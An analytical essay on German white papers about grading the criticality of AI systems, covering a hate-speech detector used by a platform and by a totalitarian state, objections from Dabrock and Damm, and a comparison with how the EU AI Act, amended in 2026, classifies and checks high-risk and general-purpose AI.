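The white paper's main claim is that the same software can deserve opposite grades. Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist and one of its lead authors, illustrated this in acatech's *AI regulation* (2021) with AI that detects hate speech. A totalitarian government can use such AI, which may seem fairly harmless at first, to find and suppress criticism. Neither she nor the white paper applies the criteria to this example. The table applies them to its use by a commercial platform that removes posts and offers appeals, and by a state that scans all domestic services and passes the hits to its police.

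| Criterion | Commercial platform | Totalitarian state |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Lost posts and missed abuse; at scale, a narrower public debate | Prison or worse for critics; a population afraid to speak |
| Spread | Every post on one platform | Every post in the country |
| Persistence | Until the operator corrects or stops the filter | As long as the government wants; the files remain |
| Controllability | Good while the filter acts on this platform alone | Poor: a hit spreads to police and other authorities |
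| Dependence | Moderate: there are other places to publish | Total |
| Vulnerability | The platform knows its rules and software better than users do | The state also controls people's liberty |
| Reversibility | Staff can restore a post, though perhaps too late | Nobody can give back years in prison |
| Legal remedies | Appeal to the platform, then a court | None that work against the state |
| Opting out and configuration (added) | Users may filter their own feed, but cannot exempt their posts | None |
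| Ability to decide (added) | Fair, if the platform explains removals | None: the scanning is secret |
| Market structure (added) | Competitors exist, though the audience may not follow | State monopoly |

The platform ends up low to medium, and higher if it dominates the market. The state's use belongs at the very top. Severity and scope for action explain most of the gap. The likelihood factors contribute less, since a global platform may scan more posts than a small dictatorship. Controllability is even misleading if an assessor takes the paper's definition literally, because it depends on whether the user can end the threat. Here the user is the government, which can stop the scanning at any moment but doesn't want to.

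A more accurate detector also does less harm on the platform but finds more critics in the dictatorship. Krafft and Zweig's matrix would be hard to apply to the dictatorship because it measures the harm of wrong decisions. The 2021 paper suits this case better because it also counts intended consequences.

A system's autonomy does not determine its grade either. The 2020 paper gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that works alone while its owners are out and unable to intervene, which may be entirely unproblematic. If the same robot collects data about the home and sends them to the manufacturer or others, its criticality rises, although it is no more autonomous than before. The paper adds that a well-secured robot with few options for intervention may be safer than a less autonomous one in the same place. It also warns against simply offsetting one dimension against the other, because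 a danger to life counts heavily even where people have many ways to intervene.

Müller-Quade's example of low criticality is a music recommender. A wrong suggestion wastes a few seconds of the listener's time, and the listener can skip the song or change provider. Even a million wrong suggestions a day would not make the system critical in this respect, because each does almost no harm.

### Case by case or by list

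The white paper favours assessing each system in its application context over declaring whole areas high-risk. A list of technologies alone cannot distinguish the two detectors, and a list of areas alone burdens harmless software along with dangerous software. The proposed procedure assigns a level to each risk factor within the sector concerned, then combines the levels into an overall judgement.

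The draft already took some account of context, since within its areas it listed particular uses, such as software that screens job applications. But its Article 7 criteria were meant for adding further uses to the list, while the white paper proposes applying such criteria to individual systems. This is more precise but takes much more work, and the white paper leaves the method unfinished. It supplies no levels, thresholds or weights, and says that fixed categories are possible only to a very limited extent for now. Two careful assessors could therefore follow it and disagree about the same product, whereas a manufacturer can look up a list before it starts to build.

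Lists have a weakness too, since companies can design around them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that they may split up or rename a high-risk system to stay below a threshold without making it much safer. Case-by-case grading makes this harder if the assessor looks at the whole installation. It would probably work best to use a list for clear cases and the white paper's criteria for disputed ones.

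### Dabrock's and Damm's objections

The paper's subtitle calls criticality a necessary but not sufficient building block of trustworthiness. The authors give two main reasons why it is not sufficient: a grade greatly simplifies a complex situation, and nobody can foresee much of the harm AI may do. They therefore describe grading as a precaution, which can start from a plausible suspicion, whereas classical risk analysis needs reliable probabilities.

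Peter Dabrock, an ethics professor at Erlangen and a co-author of the paper, goes further. If criticality depends on both the system's learning and its context, he sees two ways to regulate. Regulators can follow every change with extremely detailed rules, which would obstruct innovation. Or they can rely mainly on liability and consumer protection after the event, in which case it is doubtful that grading offers more than a first rule of thumb. In his view, an advance assessment can at best be static, technical and specific to one field. If regulators treat it as a judgement on trustworthiness, or even certify systems on that basis, they pretend to offer a safety that they cannot guarantee without non-technical measures. The people whose data the system processes would suffer most.

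Werner Damm, a specialist in safety-critical systems at Oldenburg, argues that some tools of risk analysis still work for AI. Early in a design, a team can ask what happens if each part of the system fails, a method he considers excellently suited to AI. Engineers can also work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that would cause it, and so discover whether a single failure is enough. But Damm says they cannot reliably estimate how likely those combinations are, because there is no dependable way to determine how often a learning system misclassifies. That claim is too strong for a fixed version of a system, because testers can bound its error rate for inputs like those in the test.

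Damm's point limits the likelihood half of the first dimension, but it also suggests that the white paper makes too little use of hazard analysis. The paper uses it only for orientation, because reliable probabilities are usually missing. The qualitative methods Damm recommends need no probabilities, so the paper could have made them a compulsory first step.

The authors' answer to such doubts is to add measures that apply during and after use but that lawmakers define beforehand. People should be able to complain easily, quickly and effectively, for example about discrimination, and to check what happens to their data. Rules on liability should allocate the risk by sector:

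- **Between companies,** a contract may pass responsibility to the company that uses the system. There are exceptions for decisions about staff, for medicine and for critical infrastructure.
- **Towards consumers,** a provider may not shift responsibility wholesale. Where criticality is high, lawmakers should consider leaving it with the manufacturer. A smart fridge should reorder food only with the owner's explicit permission, ideally up to a fixed quantity or price.
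- **In the public sector,** the authorities bear full responsibility and must be able to explain their AI-supported decisions at any time.

This meets part of Dabrock's objection, since he asks for much the same measures, but it does not show that the grade itself is reliable. Complaints also have limits. The white paper justifies checks in advance by saying that people harmed by AI often lack the skills and resources to act afterwards. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) also gives the difficulty of recognising and repairing harm afterwards as a main reason for regulating in advance. A rejected applicant who never learns that software sorted the applications will not complain about it. The later measures can therefore correct a wrong grade only if somebody also monitors the system without waiting for a complaint.

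### What the grading leaves out: deliberate misuse

The white paper sorts the consequences of using an AI system by whether they are intended and whether they are forbidden. For example, a self-driving car brakes at a zebra crossing, as intended. It may brake so hard that the seat belt injures the driver, which is unintended, or fail to recognise a pedestrian and run them over, which is unintended and forbidden. All of these consequences count towards criticality. Without giving a reason, the white paper expressly excludes consequences that are both intended and forbidden, misuse for illegal purposes, and military uses, although it notes that military uses can be extremely critical.

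The exclusion creates a problem for Heesen's example, because persecuting critics is an intended use of the detector and would be forbidden in a democracy. By European standards, the assessment therefore does not cover the case that is supposed to illustrate it. The assessment applies to the case only if the assessor uses the dictatorship's law, under which the persecution is legal.

A security analysis would start with a list of threats, as a Common Criteria evaluation does, but the white paper leaves this out. For the detector on the commercial platform, an analyst would ask who would gain from misusing it. A political group might feed it manipulated training examples until it deletes an opponent's posts, an employee might copy the list of flagged users, and a government might demand access to it. The white paper's substitute for likelihood, the number of ordinary uses, is a poor measure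 of the risk from any of them, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Müller-Quade and his co-authors had described manipulated training data and the theft of personal data in 2019, so the working group knew of such attacks. To cover them, an assessor has to add at least two questions to the white paper's list, namely who would want to misuse the system and how much skill and access they would need.

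## The AI Act compared with the papers' proposals, 2022 to 2026

The EU adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026 with a package known as the Digital Omnibus. Like the white papers, the Act sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses of AI. For most of the uses it lists as high-risk, however, it lets the company that builds the system check it. The similarities don't prove that the papers influenced the law, since the Commission had published its draft seven months before the 2021 white paper.

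The Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation, such as a university or a bank, that uses the system.

### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is linked to a product or because it appears on a list. The product route has two conditions, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require a third party to assess the product. Annex I covers toys, lifts, medical devices and other products. The software that reads CT scans in the 2020 cancer scenario would be high-risk under this route, because EU medical device law already requires an outside body to examine such diagnostic software.

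Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at the German accreditation body DAkkS but write in their own names, criticise this reliance on product law in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They argue that the resulting classification takes too little account of risks specific to AI. A product that needs no outside check under the law for that product stays out of the category, even if its maker adds a learning system that creates new dangers.

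The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A listed system escapes the category if it poses no significant risk, and the provider can rely on this if the system is meant only to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
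- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment;
- prepare an assessment that somebody else will make.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their behaviour or economic situation.

In its examples for education, the European Commission treats software that evaluates university applicants as high-risk, and software that translates their documents or sorts applications into undergraduate and graduate as exempt. A program that assigns children to schools by address and siblings can never be exempt, because the Commission regards such assignment as profiling.

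The exceptions provide part of the case-by-case assessment the authors wanted. But they depend on how much the software contributes to a decision, while the criteria in the 2021 white paper also include whether the people affected can avoid the decision, correct it or go elsewhere. The exceptions can also only lower a grade, so a dangerous use missing from the list stays outside the category until the Commission adds it. For example, a commercial platform's hate-speech filter is not on the list, however dominant the platform is.

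The provider decides whether an exception applies. It must document its reasons before release, enter the system in an EU database and show the documents to an authority on request. An authority can overrule the provider and fine it for deliberately choosing the wrong category. These rules are stricter than the self-grading in the 2020 white paper, which came with no such duties. The 2026 amendments weakened them slightly by removing the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry, though outsiders can still see which exception the provider claims.

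Many companies may struggle to classify their systems. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich initiative that helps companies adopt AI, assessed 106 business systems under the draft law. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, but could not classify the remaining 40%, so the share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been between 18% and 58%. The sample does not represent the market, and the final Act has clearer exceptions than the first draft.

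The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, and the consultation on them ran until 23 June. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, as the law firm Gowling WLG notes in *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*.

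### The 2020 examples under the Act

Heesen and colleagues had attached examples to five of the seven levels of their ladder. The Act treats them as follows:

| Example | What the 2020 authors wanted | Result under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter, plagiarism detection | No compulsory check | No compulsory check |
| Allocation of university places | Certification by a third party that the state appoints | High-risk, but the provider checks it alone |
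| Credit scoring by firms with great market power | Certification by a public authority | High-risk, but the provider checks it alone |
| Autonomous driving on public roads | Official approval | Official approval under vehicle law; the Act's own procedures do not apply |
| Remote biometric identification | Restriction or ban | Ban on live police use in public places, with exceptions; most other uses are high-risk |

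The AI Act and the papers' proposals agree on the least and most critical systems but differ on those in between. The Commission classifies software that watches candidates for cheating during an exam as high-risk, but not software that checks homework for plagiarism.

University admission and credit scoring belong to points 3 and 5 of Annex III. For points 2 to 8, the European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes "internal control", which involves no notified body, the Act's term for an independent test body that a member state has designated. The provider proceeds in three steps:

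1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI.
3. It verifies that the development process and the plan for monitoring the system in use match that documentation.

The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Under the 2020 paper's definitions, this is a conformity assessment by the maker, not a certification. The buyer has to rely on the maker's own statement about its product, though a false declaration has legal consequences.

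The Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that professional certifiers have limited experience with AI outside product safety. That is a good reason for a transitional period, since an incompetent outside check would cost money and create false confidence, but a weak one for a permanent rule. A maker of admission software has little incentive to look hard for discrimination, and rejected applicants cannot inspect the software themselves. The Commission can extend outside checks to these uses by a delegated act, without a new law, if it considers internal control ineffective and the test bodies have enough capacity.

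For credit scoring, the Act also ignores market power. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists software that scores people for consumer loans or mortgages as high-risk, including when a credit agency passes the scores on to lenders. Customers of small and dominant banks therefore get the same protection. The 2020 proposal would have given customers of dominant banks more protection and perhaps customers of small banks less.

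Part of the papers' context assessment appears elsewhere in the Act as a duty on deployers. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. They must describe how long and how often they will use the system, whom it affects, what harm it could do, and how people can complain. These points resemble the 2021 paper's criteria. The deployer must report the results to the authority, but a bad result does not move the system into a stricter class or trigger an outside check.

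Cars fall under Section B of Annex I, which lists laws that keep their own approval procedures. As Jacobs and colleagues note, no conformity assessment for the AI Act's requirements currently applies to vehicles. Lawmakers must take those requirements into account when they write future vehicle rules. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same section, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

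Remote biometric identification comes closest to the top of the papers' ladder. Police may use it live in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need authorisation first. For permitted high-risk uses, the provider may check the system itself only if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise a notified body must examine the system, or a public supervisory authority if the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities. Examination by a supervisory authority is the closest the Act comes to the papers' proposal for certification by a public authority.

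The face recognition in the clinic example would not count as remote identification. It only confirms that a doctor is who she says she is, and Annex III excludes that purpose from its biometric category.

### Robustness and attackers

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also make the system resilient to faults, for example with backup or fail-safe plans. These plans resemble the fallback layer that Müller-Quade and his co-authors recommended in 2019.

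The Article also lists the attacks on learning systems that the 2019 paper describes. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against manipulated training data, inputs designed to cause an error, and attacks on confidentiality. This requires much more than a conventional review of program code.

Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds and, unlike a security target under the Common Criteria, does not define the attacker. It requires measures that suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", so two providers can assume very different attackers and both declare that they comply. Under internal control, no outsider reviews a provider's assumption about the attacker before release.

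Under the AI Act, a system is presumed to meet any of Article 15's security requirements that are covered by a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme. Since 2024, there has been one such scheme based on the Common Criteria. In the clinic example, a certificate for the smart card could count as evidence for the card but not for the face recognition. The 2026 amendments confirm that a high-risk system counts as meeting the Article's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products.

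### Systems that change after release

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

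This rule addresses Müller-Quade's complaint, reported by acatech, about the cost of recertification. It also makes his demand for a lasting certificate workable, because the provider has to commit in advance to a range of changes. For example, a lender might plan to retrain its scoring model every month on new repayment data, with the same inputs and a fixed minimum accuracy for each group of customers. It can do this without a new assessment as long as it stays within the plan. If the lender starts using customers' social media posts, it has left the plan and must have the system assessed again if the change affects compliance.

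The Act also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk, specific to continued learning, that a system's biased results become its next training data. For example, a lender learns whether a customer repays only if it has granted the loan. If its model wrongly rejects a group, the lender therefore gets no repayment data that would reveal the error.

The AI Act requires the regular recertification proposed in the 2020 white paper only for systems certified by notified bodies. Their certificates expire after at most five years for Annex I systems and four years for Annex III systems, and renewal requires another assessment. Systems assessed under internal control receive no certificate and have no fixed date for reassessment. If slow drift in the admission software goes unnoticed, nothing triggers a new check. Regular recertification, which the white paper compares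 to a car inspection, would have given better protection here.

The transitional rules for older systems recreate the problem Müller-Quade described. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A private lender that buys an exempt scoring program can avoid the duties as long as the design stays the same, which is a reason to postpone improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, so a state university could not keep old admission software exempt indefinitely.

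### Monitoring, complaints and liability

Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. They must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and repair, withdraw or recall a system that no longer complies. Authorities can also order a repair, withdrawal or recall. The medicine paper had called for similar duties and powers. The 2026 amendments dropped a planned binding template for the monitoring plan. Instead, the Commission is to publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. This lets providers adapt the plan to their product but makes plans harder to compare.

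The Act comes closer to the papers' proposals on complaints than to those on certification. Anyone who has grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the market surveillance authority, which supervises products already on sale. Deployers who use an Annex III system to make or support decisions about people must tell those people, which makes it easier for a rejected applicant to complain. If the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the applicant can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

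However, a complaint does not entitle the applicant to a new decision. The authority considers complaints in its supervision, and the applicant has to pursue their own case under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

The Act does not contain the liability rules that the 2021 white paper proposed for each sector. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and makes manufacturers liable for defects that cause injury or damage to private property. This fits the proposal that manufacturers keep some responsibility towards consumers. The directive does not compensate someone merely for being unfairly rejected by a bank or a university.

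### Why a general-purpose model has no single grade

The white papers grade a system in its application context, and the Act's high-risk category also depends on the provider's intended purpose. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single context. A university could use the same model to filter spam, translate applicants' certificates and rank the applicants. The high-risk rules don't cover the spam filter, exempt the translation and apply to the ranking. A single grade for the model would be either needlessly strict for the spam filter or too lax to protect the applicants.

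The Act regulates systems by risk and general-purpose models by capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Most must also write technical documentation and give information about the model to companies that build on it, but providers of some open-source models are exempt.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation is

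*training calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,*

where parameters are the model's adjustable weights and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations and stays just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and exceeds it, though the two models may differ little in ability. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its number of users, as the 2021 paper's criteria do.

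Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. They do not need a certificate from a notified body before release. The rules for models do not establish whether a model is fit for a particular use, so somebody still has to assess the finished system.

A customer can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow, for example if a university uses a general chatbot to rank applicants. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case the university would have much less help in assessing a system it did not build, and the sensible course would be not to use the chatbot for this purpose.

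According to the law firm Freshfields, under the draft guidelines a provider cannot keep its product out of the high-risk category just by adding a clause that excludes high-risk uses, and must describe the intended use across its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This makes it harder to sell a chatbot as a recruitment tool while forbidding recruitment in the terms of service.

### The position in late 2026

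As of December 2026, the main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Act's bans have mostly applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, such as admission and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

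Parliament and Council give late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the main reasons. These are "harmonised standards". If a provider follows one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, the Act presumes that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission had asked the European standards organisations to deliver them by April 2025. The 2020 white paper's warning about missing standards was still relevant almost six years later.

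If no standard or official substitute exists, a provider of remote biometric identification must have its system checked by a notified body. A provider of admission software still checks its own system, but has no agreed measure of what is good enough. The second situation is worse for the people affected, because neither an outside examiner nor a public standard limits the provider's judgement.

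Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to the amendments for a different reason. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes more cosmetic than real, so that the EU has only gained time. She is right that postponing the duties does not make them lighter. But lighter duties would still leave admission and credit scoring without independent checks, and the extra time could help if standards bodies and authorities use it to prepare.

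A German government draft law of 2025 gives the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) the central role in supervising the Act. Test bodies that already examine products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them if the authorities have checked their competence and independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028.

The amendments also introduced codes that show which kinds of AI a test body is competent to examine. Separate codes cover systems that process images, systems that learn from their environment, generative AI, and emerging technologies including AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The codes address the lack of expertise described in the 2020 paper, since a body that can test an image classifier may know little about agents, but they do not provide test methods.

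### Müller-Quade's position since the white papers

In 2022, Müller-Quade's working group returned to the subject of attackers in a white paper on preventing the misuse of AI systems, written with Plattform Lernende Systeme's group on hostile environments. The two groups recommend looking openly at a technology's weaknesses and considering perpetrators' possible motives and perspectives in each application context. This fills much of the gap left by the 2021 paper, which had excluded illegal misuse from criticality. It would also be a useful addition to Article 15, because a provider that has to describe the attackers it expects can no longer assume harmless ones without saying so.

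Müller-Quade's known personal statements on certification are from 2020, apart from the undated interview with the platform. None of them deals with the adopted Act, language models or AI agents, so there is no basis for saying that he approves of internal control or has changed his mind about outside checks.
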